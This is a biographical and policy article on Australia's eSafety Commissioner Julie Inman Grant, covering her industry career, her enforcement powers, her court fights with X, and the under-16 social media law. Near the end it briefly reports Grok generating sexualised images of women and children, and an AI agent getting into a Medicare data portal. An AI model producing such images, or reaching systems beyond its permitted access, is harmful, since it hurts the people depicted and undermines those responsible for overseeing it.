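# Julie Inman Grant: from technology company policy roles to Australia's eSafety Commissioner

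## What did Julie Inman Grant do before she became a regulator?

Julie Inman Grant is an American-born Australian official who has led Australia's online safety regulator since January 2017. Her title, eSafety Commissioner, is also the name of the agency, which is called eSafety for short. eSafety takes complaints from the public about cyberbullying of children, serious online abuse of adults, intimate images shared without consent, and illegal content such as child sexual abuse material. It can order a service to remove material within a set time (a removal notice) or require a company to report what it does to keep users safe (a transparency notice). It also enforces binding industry codes and standards and, since 10 December 2025, the rule that certain platforms must take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The rest of its work is research and education. eSafety's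 *Our Commissioner* describes it as the first government agency of its kind in the world. Her second five-year term ends in 2027, and *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) already called her the outgoing Commissioner in October 2026. Before she took the job, she spent about twenty years representing technology companies to governments, mostly at Microsoft.

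### Washington, 1991 to 2000

Inman Grant grew up in Seattle and went to Boston University, where she started in computer science, gave it up and graduated in international relations. She thought briefly about working for the CIA, according to BBC News' *The woman tasked with kicking Australian kids off social media* (2026), but went to Congress instead. In 1991 and 1992 she was a legislative assistant to John Miller, the Republican who represented her home district. A legislative assistant follows a set of subjects for a member of Congress, reads the bills and advises on them. Hers were social issues until Miller looked over her cubicle one day and asked her to take on technology as well, because the district had a little company in it named Microsoft. That is how she told it to Samarthya-Howard (2024), in *We have to do a better job of putting the burden back*. ("Little" is a storyteller's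 word: Microsoft's software already ran most of the world's personal computers.)

The next three years are the least documented. She told the podcast host Fairbrother (2019), in *Safeguarding podcast*, that she lived in Europe for a while and worked out of Brussels. She took a master's degree in international communication at American University in Washington. She also worked in the non-profit sector, according to *Julie Inman Grant*, a profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). eSafety says that work was in Washington, but neither source names the employer.

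Microsoft hired her in 1995 to work in government affairs in Washington, which is lobbying in the broad sense. People in such jobs track draft laws, put the company's case to legislators and officials, build alliances with other firms and charities, and warn their own executives about what governments are likely to demand. Accounts differ on whether she was Microsoft's first lobbyist in the capital, so it is safer to call her one of the first. She told Fairbrother that she was the first, and an older biography from the Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), an international non-profit, credits her with establishing the Washington office. The IAPP profile, whose text dates from soon after she left the company, says only that she was one of the first, and she said the same in 2024.

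In Washington in the 1990s, she worked on many of the issues the software industry cared about, including trade with China, patents, tax and visas for skilled foreign workers. She also worked on encryption at the time of the Clipper Chip, a government-backed device that would have let officials decrypt private communications. She helped organize the Clinton White House's first summit on online safety, and at the end of the decade she was closely involved in the Justice Department's antitrust case against Microsoft.

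Of the items on that list, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 matters most for what came later. It protects online services from liability for what their users post, so someone defamed in a forum post can sue its author but generally not the forum. Inman Grant told Samarthya-Howard that she shaped the Act, including Section 230. This is her own account, and she had been at Microsoft for about a year at most when the Act became law. The industry's argument is clearer. In *How a single letter changed the world* (Inman Grant, 2024), a lecture she gave in Sydney, she recalled companies telling Washington that regulation would slow innovation, growth and America's lead in technology, and pledging to deal with any wrongs themselves. She argued the point over a Thanksgiving dinner in London in 1997 with John Perry Barlow, who had told governments to stay out of the internet altogether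 in his *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*.

Nearly thirty years later, Inman Grant said it had been "a little naïve" to trust an untested industry to regulate itself. By her account, she and her colleagues sincerely believed at the time that heavy regulation and tax would stop the internet from developing, and they never expected the law to stay unchanged for 28 years.

### Microsoft in Australia, Asia and Redmond, 2000 to 2012

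In 2000 she asked Microsoft for a posting abroad, and the company sent her to Australia as head of corporate affairs for Australia and New Zealand. She built the local government, industry and community programmes from nothing. In 2005 she became regional director of internet safety, privacy and security for the Asia-Pacific. In that job she also worked with a group of the region's governments on common approaches to data privacy. Her arguments from 2005 on are recorded in documents from the time, which are better evidence than interviews given years later.

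The fullest source is a set of slides that Inman Grant (2008) presented in Brisbane. They draw on her 2007 regional study of the laws on computer security, privacy, spam and child safety in fourteen places from Australia to Vietnam. The study compared each country's statutes with a benchmark. For computer crime, the benchmark was the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, which lists offences such as illegal access, interference with data, and computer fraud. Australia, New Zealand and Singapore matched it well, while India and Indonesia matched it poorly. She advised governments to review their cybercrime laws, fill the gaps and build up the police's ability to enforce them, in partnership with the companies that owned the infrastructure.

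So Inman Grant was calling for more laws while she worked at Microsoft, but these were mainly laws against hackers and fraudsters, and they would have required little of the companies whose products those criminals exploited. Microsoft went somewhat further on child safety. With the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children, it pressed for laws that would make it a crime to possess child sexual abuse material even for personal use and would require internet service providers to report suspected offenders. In Asian Pacific Post's *Online child safety laws lacking in Asia*, Inman Grant argued that laws should be consistent between countries because cybercrime crosses the borders that limit each country's laws. She has continued to make this argument as a regulator, but now directs it at the companies.

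She ran programmes as well as arguing for policies. Microsoft's *We have to keep children safe online* describes how Philip Meyer's young daughter mistyped a search and landed on explicit material. Meyer, a Microsoft employee, then suggested copying a British scheme that taught parents about online risks. Inman Grant took the idea to the Australian Federal Police, set up ThinkUKnow Australia, and handed it to Meyer. The police own the programme, and Microsoft volunteers still present alongside officers in schools and community centres.

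In 2009 she moved to Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, near Seattle, to lead its privacy and internet safety policy worldwide. Her public work included a company blog post for Safer Internet Day in February 2010, which had the slogan "Think B4U Post!" Inman Grant wrote that 79 percent of hiring managers and recruiters looked up candidates online, and she worried that many people did not realise this. She also announced that 650 Microsoft volunteers in Europe were training more than 50,000 parents, teachers and children. In a feature from the previous month, she explained that an online reputation is an asset or a liability depending on how its owner manages it (Microsoft, 2010). Nearly all the advice in the two pieces is for users. They contain little about what companies should change in their own products, apart from a customised browser that made it easier to report abuse in Britain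 and a mention of voluntary European principles for social networks.

She later described the same years quite differently, telling Samarthya-Howard that she wrote Microsoft's first trust and safety strategy and that in 2010 she tried unsuccessfully to get the company to build in protections before release, the principle she now promotes as Safety by Design. Both accounts can be accurate, since a company's outreach director does not air internal arguments on its blog. But the public record shows a conventional programme of user education, and her recollection is the only evidence of her dissent. She recalled that Microsoft was turning towards business customers and had lost interest in harms to individuals, although abusers were known to use Skype and Xbox. She concluded that she would gain no more influence there, and left.

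Inman Grant worked at Microsoft for 17 years, from 1995 to 2012, and joined Twitter in 2014. According to the IAPP profile, after leaving Microsoft she became managing director of S2P2 Strategies, a Sydney consultancy that advised companies, non-profits and governments on security, safety, privacy and public policy. Most short biographies are unclear about this period. BBC News reports that she moved straight from Microsoft to Twitter, and in interviews she tends to list the employers one after another. The "two decades" in industry in her official biography therefore adds up 17 years at Microsoft, two at Twitter and less than one at Adobe, and leaves out the consultancy.

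### Twitter and Adobe, 2014 to 2016

At Twitter, she was director of public policy for Australia and South-East Asia and set up the company's policy, safety and philanthropy work in the region. She joined believing, because of the Arab Spring, that social media let ordinary people speak truth to power. While working there, she told Samarthya-Howard, she saw how bad the abuse was and how much of it fell on women, Indigenous Australians, gay and transgender people, migrant communities and people with disabilities.

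Inman Grant remembered one case in which someone reported that nude pictures of them were all over Twitter, and the company responded by asking them to upload identification. She accepted that Twitter might need to verify who the person was, but complained that it resorted to paperwork because it had no framework for dealing with someone who was being harmed at that moment.

Inman Grant had more freedom to act at Twitter than at Microsoft, partly because Twitter had about 3,500 employees to Microsoft's 125,000. She created Position of Strength, which she describes as Twitter's first programme for women's safety and empowerment. While she was there, the company also introduced a mute button, let third parties report abuse on a victim's behalf, and cut the time needed to fill in an abuse report from 90 seconds to 30. The shorter form led to more reports, which meant more work for moderators.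 She shares the credit for these changes with colleagues and gives no figures on whether abuse fell.

The return of Jack Dorsey, Twitter's co-founder, as chief executive in 2015 led to Inman Grant's departure. Dorsey preferred to give users tools to protect themselves. She recalls telling him that this put the burden back on the user, and that a person under a coordinated pile-on cannot be responsible for their own safety while the platform is carrying the attack. Her two years at Twitter probably did more than anything at Microsoft to move her from the user-focused approach of "Think B4U Post!" to this view. She left once she felt she could no longer defend the company in public, which was her job.

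The software company Adobe hired her in 2016 to run government relations across the Asia-Pacific. She stayed less than a year and has said little about it, except that she found no strong culture of corporate social responsibility at the company. The Australian government announced her appointment as Commissioner on 23 November 2016.

### Inside knowledge, or closeness to the industry?

Inman Grant told Samarthya-Howard that the commissioner's post required substantial experience in the internet or telecommunications industry. She attributed this requirement to Malcolm Turnbull, a former technology entrepreneur who was the responsible minister when the government created the office and prime minister when she was appointed. By her account, he thought a regulator who did not understand what drives technology companies could not anticipate their arguments or judge what they were able to do.

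Paul Fletcher, a former communications minister who helped to appoint her, praised her vigour and courage to BBC News, and her predecessor, Alastair MacGibbon, called her tenure extraordinary. Neither is a detached judge, and her methods are better evidence of whether her industry experience helped. She told Fairbrother that at Microsoft she used to ask which of three things would make the company act on safety: a threat to its reputation, to its revenue, or from regulation. She has used the answer as Commissioner. In her 2024 lecture, she said that damage to reputation and revenue generally moves companies more than regulation alone, and that some of the improvements her transparency notices had produced came from naming and shaming. Someone from outside the industry might have learned this too, but perhaps more slowly.

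The case that Inman Grant is close to the technology industry starts with her first years at Microsoft, when she helped defend Section 230, the hands-off settlement whose results she now regulates. She was also accommodating early in her time as commissioner. She drew up the Safety by Design principles by seeking consensus with the companies, and told Fairbrother in 2019 that she was not trying to run them out of business. When Fairbrother asked why platforms would reveal how their algorithms worked, she agreed that these were trade secrets and said she was not asking for that. People funded by the industry have also been comfortable with her. Stephen Balkam heads the Family Online Safety Institute, which takes money from companies including Google and Comcast. He opposes the under-16s law, but said in Tech Policy Press' *Australian regulator girds for fight over social media ban for kids*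 that there was nobody he would rather put in charge of a controversial rule.

Some of that accommodation came from weak powers rather than sympathy. In 2019 the most she could fine a platform over cyberbullying material was about $26,000 a day, which she conceded was not a huge amount, so she had to rely on goodwill. Once she had stronger powers, she used them on her former employers too. By July 2024 she had sent transparency notices covering 30 services, including Microsoft and X (formerly Twitter), on subjects that included harmful algorithms, and she was soon in court with X over whether it had to answer. If closeness to the industry shaped her work, it shows in the cooperative style of her early years, which she has since moved well away from. In a November 2026 statement marking ten years in the role, reported in Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny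 of online platforms*, she said that companies' policies and assurances were not enough to show that their safeguards work, and that regulators need the power and technical skill to examine the systems for themselves.

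## How was she appointed, and how did the office grow up to her reappointment in 2022?

When Inman Grant took over in January 2017, the office was eighteen months old and its founding Act dealt mainly with the cyberbullying of children. By the time the government reappointed her five years later, she could also act on behalf of adults and write binding rules for sections of the internet industry.

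### The office she inherited

Parliament created the post of Children's eSafety Commissioner in a law that took effect on 1 July 2015. Butler explained in *Bills Digest no. 78 2014–15* (2015), a parliamentary library briefing, that schools could settle some bullying cases but the police had the resources to investigate only the most serious of the rest, which left a gap. Both main parties supported the bill, and several members complained that platforms were slow to take bullying down. One of them, Ed Husic, pointed to Twitter, whose chief executive had admitted that it handled the problem badly. Inman Grant was then Twitter's public policy director for the region.

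Contrary to some accounts, the Commissioner had formal powers before 2021, under the Federal Register of Legislation's *Enhancing Online Safety for Children Act 2015* (2015). The Act sorted social media services into two tiers. A company could apply to join tier 1 if its terms of use banned cyberbullying, it ran a complaints scheme and it named a contact person. The Commissioner could only request that a tier 1 service remove material within 48 hours. If the company ignored the request, she could publish a statement saying so, and after repeated failures over a year the service could lose its tier 1 status.

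Tier 2 was for large services that stayed out of tier 1 or were removed from it, and for any service that asked to join tier 2. The minister placed a service in tier 2 on the Commissioner's recommendation. She could then issue a binding notice with the same 48-hour limit, and a company that disobeyed faced a civil penalty of up to 100 penalty units. (Australian federal laws state fines in penalty units so that the government can raise them all at once by changing the unit's value.) The Commissioner could also order the person who posted the material to take it down, stop posting more and apologise. If that person refused, she could seek a court injunction but not a fine.

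The removal scheme covered social media but not messaging services or online games, and it did not protect adults. The Act also gave the Commissioner an older scheme for illegal online content, previously run by the broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA).

Alastair MacGibbon was the first Commissioner. He left in 2016 to become the prime minister's special adviser on cyber security, Computerworld reported, and Andree Wright filled in until the government found a successor.

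### The appointment, November 2016

The communications minister, Mitch Fifield (2016), and the minister for women, Michaelia Cash, announced Inman Grant's appointment on 23 November 2016. Cash's presence reflects the government's aim of expanding the office to lead the response to "revenge porn". This is now usually called image-based abuse, and means sharing or threatening to share an intimate image without the consent of the person in it. The ministers also announced that the office would drop "Children's" from its name.

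The ministers based their case for Inman Grant on her 25 years of work on technology, public policy and online safety. They cited the 1996 online safety summit in Washington, her women's safety programme at Twitter and her work with Australian police. They also credited her with an important role in developing the 2015 Act. She was a policy director at Twitter when she helped to shape that law, which she would now enforce against platforms, but the ministers presented her role purely as a qualification.

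Under the 2015 Act, the minister had to be satisfied that the candidate had substantial experience or knowledge, and significant standing, in at least one of five fields: the operation of social media services, the operation of the internet industry, public engagement on online safety, communications policy, and child welfare. A candidate therefore did not need an industry background, although Inman Grant has since said that the post required one. Malcolm Turnbull may well have wanted someone from the industry, but the law would have let him choose a children's advocate.

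At the press conference that morning, Mitch Fifield explained why the government wanted civil penalties for image-based abuse when a federal criminal offence already covered menacing or harassing someone online. Prosecutors had used it to bring 691 charges against 397 people, but criminal cases were slow and could be distressing for victims. Cash said many victims had told her they only wanted the image taken down. A reporter asked how realistic it was to expect overseas websites to remove images. Inman Grant conceded there was "no button to push" and said she would rely on police contacts, other regulators and the websites' own safety staff. When the reporter pressed her about a man running a site from his bedroom in Eastern Europe, she compared the problem to whack-a-mole and said the office should concentrate on the tools Australia could use locally.

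The new job came with no new powers. The ministers said the Commissioner's legal powers over cyberbullying would still apply only to children, and the office would offer adults advice and a way to report abuse.

### A wider remit, 2017 to 2019

On 23 June 2017, the *Enhancing Online Safety for Children Act 2015* became the *Enhancing Online Safety Act 2015*, and the Commissioner's general functions expanded to cover the online safety of all Australians. Four months later, Inman Grant (2017), in *Opening Statement for Senate Estimates*, described the office's work under this wider remit to a parliamentary committee. The office had built a website for young people after finding that six in ten had seen racism, hate or terrorist content online. It had also worked on Be Connected, a programme to teach digital skills to older Australians, only 51 percent of whom used the internet.

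The third project was a portal where victims of image-based abuse could report it and get help, which she called the first such portal run by a government. It had almost 6,000 visits in its first week but received only nine official reports. Inman Grant told the committee that reporting is often the hardest step for a victim, though many of the visitors may just have been curious, given the press coverage.

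Her statement also shows how she used her powers. Reports of cyberbullying were up by almost half on the year before, to 169 so far in 2017. The office had resolved almost 600 cases, a figure that must include earlier years, without using what she called "our formal powers". Platforms have a reason to comply with a polite request if they know a formal notice may follow, so a low count of notices is weak evidence about how much the powers mattered. Child sexual abuse material took up far more of the office's effort than bullying. Staff had completed more than 9,000 investigations that year, and over 70 percent of the content was serious enough to refer to the police.

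The penalties the ministers promised in 2016 took almost two years to introduce. The version of the Act in force on 1 September 2018 contains new divisions that let people complain to the Commissioner about intimate images or formally object to them. So for most of its first year, the portal took reports from adults but was not backed by a scheme that could punish the people who had posted the images.

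The office's role expanded again after March 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live. Copies of the video spread across the internet, and in September the Commissioner directed Australian internet providers to keep blocking websites that hosted it. Unlike a removal notice, this order went to the internet providers and cut off access to sites whose owners would not cooperate. The 2015 Act had not been written with such orders in mind, and in 2021 Parliament gave her a power designed for them.

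### Safety by Design

All of these powers apply after someone has posted something harmful. Safety by Design is Inman Grant's attempt to get companies to act earlier, while they are still planning a product. The first of its three principles is that providers are responsible for safety and should not leave the burden to users. The second is that users should have real control over their experience, for example through strict default settings. The third is that companies should be open about how they handle safety and answer for the results.

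eSafety dates the launch of the global initiative to 2021, some two years after she began discussing the principles in public. That year the office released self-assessment tools, one for start-ups and one for larger companies, which take a firm through questions about its leadership, policies and product features and point out weaknesses. The scheme is voluntary, so a company that scores badly faces no penalty.

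In a November 2022 podcast, Inman Grant said that she "brought the concept of Safety by Design to Microsoft over 10 years ago". By her own account, the company did not take up the idea, so "brought" can only mean that she proposed it.

### The Online Safety Act 2021

The communications minister, Paul Fletcher, introduced the bill in February 2021, Parliament passed it in June, and it took effect on 23 January 2022. The *Online Safety Act 2021* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021) abolished the two tiers, so every service within its scope can receive binding orders. It also covers many more services, including online games, messaging and content-sharing sites, and cut the time limit for removal from 48 hours to 24 (eSafety Commissioner, *Online Safety Act 2021 Fact sheet*). Under the Act, material counts as removed once users in Australia can no longer reach it, even if it stays up for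 everyone else.

The scheme for children kept the 2015 definition of cyberbullying. Material met that definition only if an ordinary reasonable person would conclude that it was probably intended to affect a particular Australian child and was likely to seriously threaten, intimidate, harass or humiliate that child.

The scheme for adults was new, and Parliament set a higher threshold than for children. An ordinary reasonable person would have to conclude that the poster probably intended to cause serious harm to a particular adult. Serious harm can be physical or mental, but ordinary distress, grief, fear or anger is not enough. A reasonable person in the victim's position must also find the material menacing, harassing or offensive. A cruel insult will usually fail the adult test, even if the same words sent to a fourteen-year-old would meet the test for children.

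The Act prohibits posting or threatening to post an intimate image without consent, and anyone who does so is directly liable to a penalty. Consent must be express, voluntary and informed, and a child cannot give it. The ban covers altered images, as well as images of a person without religious or cultural dress that they always wear in public. People can also object to an image that they once agreed to have online.

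The scheme for illegal and restricted content relies on Australia's film classification system. Class 1 is material that the censors would refuse to classify, such as child sexual abuse material and material that promotes terrorism. The Commissioner can order services anywhere in the world to remove class 1 material that people in Australia can access. Class 2 is mostly pornography and other material for adults only, and she can order its removal only if the service is provided from Australia or the material is hosted there. If a company ignores an order about class 1 material, she can in some circumstances tell search engines to delete links to the material or app stores to remove the app. In extreme cases she can ask the Federal Court to shut the service down.

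The blocking power created in response to the Christchurch attack covers material that depicts, promotes, incites or gives instruction in extreme violence. To use it, the Commissioner must be satisfied that the material's availability is likely to cause significant harm to the Australian community. Unusually, she does not have to hear the other side first, but an order lasts at most three months, and she must issue a new one to continue the block. Exemptions cover public-interest journalism, research and art.

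Two further parts of the Act deal with how companies run their services. The first is a set of basic online safety expectations, which the minister writes. Among other things, a service should take reasonable steps to ensure that people can use it safely, an idea close to Safety by Design. Courts cannot enforce the expectations, but the Commissioner can send a company a transparency notice, which the Act calls a reporting notice, requiring it to report how far it has met them. The company has at least 28 days to answer and can be fined if it does not. It cannot refuse on the grounds that the answer would incriminate it.

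The second is the system of industry codes and standards. The Act divides the industry into eight sections, from social media and search engines to app stores and equipment makers. Industry associations draft a code for their section and consult the public for at least 30 days. The Commissioner registers the code if it contains "appropriate community safeguards" on matters important to the community. If she refuses, or the industry produces no code, she can write a standard herself. A company that breaks a code first gets a direction to comply and risks a penalty only if it ignores that direction, but one that breaks a standard is liable at once. This gives companies a reason to offer a code that she will accept.

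### One complaint, from report to penalty

Suppose a woman in Perth finds posts on a social network that threaten to hurt her and give her address. She reports them to the platform at 9 a.m. on Monday, and the platform has 48 hours to remove them. If they are still up at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, she can complain to eSafety, and she has to attach proof of her first report, such as the receipt or a screenshot.

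eSafety then decides whether the posts meet the test for adult cyber abuse. The Act sets no deadline for this step, so it is the one part of the process whose length she cannot predict. If the Commissioner is satisfied by Thursday noon, she can issue a removal notice, and the platform has until noon on Friday to take all reasonable steps to comply. She can send the same order to the person who wrote the posts or to the company that hosts them. If she refuses to issue a notice, she must tell the complainant so in writing.

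The Commissioner can give a platform that disobeys a formal warning or an infringement notice, which is a fine it can pay to avoid going to court. She can also accept a binding promise to do better, or ask a court for an injunction or a civil penalty. The maximum penalty for an individual is 500 penalty units. When the Act began, that was A$111,000, and the maximum for a corporation was A$555,000, according to *Tightening the law around online content*, a guide by the Australian law firm Coleman Greig. Half a million dollars is trivial for a large platform, which supports Inman Grant's view that damage to a company's reputation usually influences it more than a fine.

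A bullied child follows the same route, including the 48-hour wait. A victim of image-based abuse can go straight to eSafety, and the Commissioner can act on class 1 material without a complaint.

### Money and staff

The office started small, with the government planning to give it $6.7 million in 2014–15 and about $11 million a year after that, according to Butler, so about $11 million was planned for Inman Grant's first year. The Commissioner controlled the spending but had no staff of her own. The 2015 Act required ACMA to lend her its staff, and the 2021 Act kept that basic arrangement. She does not take orders from ACMA, though the minister can give her general directions.

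The larger remit brought a bigger budget and more staff. eSafety credits Inman Grant with overseeing significant increases in both in 2021 but gives no totals. In May that year, the office was preparing for the new Act with 20 extra staff and a $3 million software pilot.

### Reappointment

The government reappointed her on 23 January 2022, the day the Online Safety Act took effect. Her new term was five years, the longest the law allows. The minister, Paul Fletcher, said in *eSafety Commissioner reappointed* (2022) that keeping her would give certainty to the community organisations and companies that had been working with the office, and again cited her experience in big technology companies as a strength.

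There was also a practical reason to keep her in the post. Parliament wanted an industry code in place for each of the eight sections within six months, or a standard within twelve, and she had not yet registered any when her second term began.

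## How has she used her powers since 2022, and what do critics say?

Inman Grant registered the first industry codes in June 2023. She had rejected the drafts for two sections of the industry, and wrote standards for them herself. Her disputes with X, formerly Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022, drew far more attention.

### X and the unanswered questions

In February 2023 she sent Twitter (now X) a transparency notice about how it dealt with child sexual abuse material. The company left some questions unanswered, including how quickly it responded to reports. In October eSafety issued an infringement notice for A$610,500. X did not pay, so eSafety asked the Federal Court for a civil penalty. X asked the court to rule that it had not been required to answer the notice.

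X Corp. argued that it did not have to answer the notice because eSafety had sent it to Twitter Inc., which no longer existed. Twitter had merged into X Corp. in March 2023, before the deadline for answers. The court rejected this argument in October 2024 because Twitter's obligations had passed to X Corp. with the merger, and an appeal failed in July 2025. The sum at stake was small for X, but if it had won, other foreign companies would have learned how to escape a notice by reorganising themselves.

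She has kept using these notices, mostly to embarrass companies into acting. In her *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* in February 2026, she told a parliamentary committee that her latest transparency report showed eight of the largest technology companies continually failing to stop predators from using all of their services for child sexual exploitation and extortion.

### The church stabbing video

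On 15 April 2024 a teenager stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a livestreamed service at a church in western Sydney. The bishop survived, and the footage spread quickly. The next day Inman Grant ordered Meta and X to remove it as class 1 material, the most serious category under the Online Safety Act. Meta complied. X called the order unlawful and blocked the posts for users in Australia only.

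Under the Act, material counts as removed once users in Australia cannot reach it. X's block appeared to meet this test, but anyone in Australia could get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Inman Grant therefore argued that X had to hide the posts from everyone in the world. Musk replied that if one country could require this, any country could control the whole internet. The bishop himself did not want the footage taken down.

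The Federal Court first granted a temporary order that X hide the posts worldwide, but on 13 May Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend it. The Act requires a company to take "all reasonable steps" to remove material. Kennett accepted that X might reasonably choose to block the posts worldwide, but did not think the Act could compel it to. On Inman Grant's reading, an Australian official would be deciding what people in every other country could see on an American company's service, and he doubted that Parliament had intended this. Courts usually presume that a national law respects the authority of other countries unless it clearly says otherwise. He also thought most other countries would probably ignore or disparage such an order.

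Inman Grant dropped the case on 5 June. Blake and Costorphan, in *Tech bully Elon Musk's big win*, called this a decisive blow by Musk. She said that she had weighed the several cases her office was fighting at once, that she stood by the removal notice, and that she had only wanted to stop extremely violent footage from going viral. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal could still reconsider whether she should have issued the notice, but it could not set a binding precedent on how far the Act reaches. Kennett had ruled only on a temporary order, so no court has finally decided that question, though a future Commissioner would find his reasoning hard to overcome.

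Later events strengthened her argument about harm. The teenager who murdered three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024 had searched X for the Sydney footage shortly before he left home. That is a reason for removing such videos worldwide, but it does not solve the legal problem that an Australian law would govern what a British user could find on an American service.

### A notice overturned

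Her office lost more clearly in a case about an insult. In early 2024 Chris Elston, a Canadian campaigner against medical treatment for transgender children, posted on X about Teddy Cook, a transgender Australian health advocate whom the World Health Organization had chosen for an expert panel. Elston disparaged the choice and referred to Cook as a woman. eSafety classified the post as adult cyber abuse and ordered X to remove it. X blocked it in Australia, and X and Elston asked for a review.

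In July 2025 the Administrative Review Tribunal, which had replaced the Appeals Tribunal, cancelled the notice. The tribunal found the post degrading but was not satisfied that Elston probably meant to cause Cook serious harm, which the adult scheme requires. It thought he meant to express his views about gender. Parliament had set the threshold high with this sort of case in mind, and her office had misjudged it. This case supports free speech critics better than the stabbing video case does, because few people disputed that the video was violent and the argument was mostly about jurisdiction.

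Her main court case of 2026 avoids both difficulties because it concerns how a service handles a whole class of illegal material. In the middle of the year, eSafety sued the provider of the messaging service Telegram, alleging it had failed to detect, disrupt, deter and remove pro-terror material, including videos of executions and mass shootings. It was the first such action under the codes and standards for unlawful material. The maximum penalty was A$54.6 million, about a hundred times the maximum fine for a company when the Act began.

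### The social media minimum age

Inman Grant is best known abroad for Australia's social media age limit, though she was not an early champion of it. In mid-2024, as both main parties moved towards the policy, her office warned a parliamentary committee that restrictions could cut some young people off from support and lead others to use social media in secret or move to services with weaker protections. Parliament passed the law that November and made her responsible for enforcing it. She calls it a "social media delay" rather than a ban. The label is partly salesmanship, but it also describes the law, which penalises platforms that let under-16s hold accounts and does not penalise the children or their parents.

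By February 2026 the platforms had restricted 4.7 million accounts. Inman Grant told the Senate committee this was a "stunning success", pointing out that Australia has only 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15. That comparison also shows that the number is a poor measure of the policy, because one child can have accounts on several platforms, some of them unused, and can open another after losing the first.

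A better measure came in the middle of the year from an eSafety study that is following more than 4,000 children and families for two years. Among children aged 10 to 15, the share with a social media account fell from 52.4 percent to 42.1 percent in the first three months. If the 2.5 million children are spread evenly by age, a little under 200,000 fewer children had an account. Most of those who had accounts before the law took effect had kept them or made new ones, mainly because the platforms' age checks did not work well. The true fall may be smaller, since some children will not admit to an account they are not supposed to have. Parents also knew less than before about what their children were doing on social media, particularly girls and those aged 10 to 12, which is close to the secrecy her office had warned about in 2024.

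Inman Grant acknowledged that providers had not effectively kept under-16s off their platforms in the first three months, which matched the concerns in her compliance update of March 2026. She reported some improvement since then, but said significant concerns remained and investigations were continuing.

Critics have complained that she was too slow to punish anyone and that she was seeking too much power to do so. She has defended her pace by saying that the law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps", that a court has to decide on evidence whether they did, and that some platforms had previously only asked users their age. "This is not dalliance; it is due diligence," she told the Senate committee in February. She also compared the law with speed limits and campaigns against smoking, which took years to change behaviour. Her defence is fair for the first few months but gets weaker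 the longer platforms go without a penalty.

She asked Parliament for help with the evidence, and the communications minister, Anika Wells, said she had requested additional powers because she needed to take the big companies to court (Australian Government, *Doorstop Canberra*). The resulting bill would give her stronger powers and double the potential penalties for technology firms (iTnews, *Gov to give eSafety Commissioner stronger powers*). The House of Representatives passed it on 1 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *House of Representatives passed Online Safety Amendment*, 2026), and a Senate committee backed it in August (So, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*, 2026).

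*Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* (2026), from the Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank, called the new powers a licence for "regulatory fishing expeditions". An opinion piece in The Spectator Australia (2026) objected more specifically to the bill letting the Commissioner compel "a person" to produce documents about how companies were complying. It argued that this could include a parent or even a child, who would face a fine of A$364,000 for refusing. The government says it is aiming at the social media companies, and a regulator gathering evidence about Instagram's age checks has little reason to fine a thirteen-year-old. But Parliament could exempt families if nobody intends to use the power on them.

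The law has also prompted changes in app stores, which it does not directly regulate. Apple and Google chose Australia as a pilot market for tools that let parents share a child's age range with apps. Google's tool sends only a range, such as 16 to 17, so an app doesn't need a birth date or an identity document. Parents have to opt in, though, and the tools will do little unless social media companies act on the information. Inman Grant said that any platform that refused the information would raise serious questions about its commitment to finding out its users' ages.

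### Chatbots and sexual deepfakes

When ChatGPT was new, Inman Grant wrote an opinion piece titled "To Regulate or Not to Regulate AI: That is not the question". She wrote that the new systems were not sentient, "so far", but posed a genuine threat. eSafety released the piece under freedom of information law in its *Log 199 Document Set* (2026). Her office has mostly treated AI as a new source of harms it already handled, especially sexual images made without consent and material unsuitable for children.

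The image-based abuse scheme already covered altered pictures, so she did not need a new law to act on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos. In September 2025, after a case lasting about two years, the Federal Court ordered Anthony Rotondo to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfake pornography of several prominent Australian women. Such lawsuits can deter people who post these images, but they are far too slow to deal with every teenager who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate.

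She has therefore also targeted the tools. Her office took action against one of the most widely used "nudifying" sites, which students had used in Australian schools, and she told the Senate committee that she would remind app stores of their duties under their industry code. She had some evidence that this could work. After eSafety raised the problem of chat apps that pair strangers at random and can connect children with sexual predators, Apple removed or issued warnings to more than 100 such apps and closed dozens of developer accounts.

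In early 2026, Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, drew worldwide complaints for producing sexualised images of women and children. In February she had two related investigations open, one into xAI and one into illegal content on X.

The rules for chatbots came through the industry codes. In June 2025 she accepted three codes, for search engines, hosting companies and internet providers, meant to keep children away from pornography and other unsuitable material. Everingham's *eSafety Commissioner to register three adult content codes* reported that she wanted stronger commitments before she would register five more, including those for social media and AI systems. She registered the remaining codes that September, and the chatbot rules took effect in March 2026. They require companies to stop AI companions, chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, from having sexual conversations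 with children or encouraging them to harm themselves. To do this, companies must know roughly how old their users are, so the rules depend on the same age checks that have worked poorly on social media.

In October 2026, as she prepared to give evidence to a federal inquiry into AI, she called for better protection from harmful AI content for young Australians and other vulnerable people, according to The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026). The next month, she called for regulators to examine companies' systems for themselves, including AI systems, Telecompaper reported. Her office had already taken steps towards this with other services. It had told the gaming platform Roblox that it would test whether the company had kept nine safety promises from the previous year, especially those meant to separate children from adults.

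Her successor may not be the main regulator of AI, however. According to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, the government proposed a separate AI safety regulator in November after an AI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A body concerned with such incidents would not necessarily take over regulating sexual deepfakes or children's chatbots, but the two regulators would have to agree on who handles a product such as Grok.

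### The Digital Duty of Care

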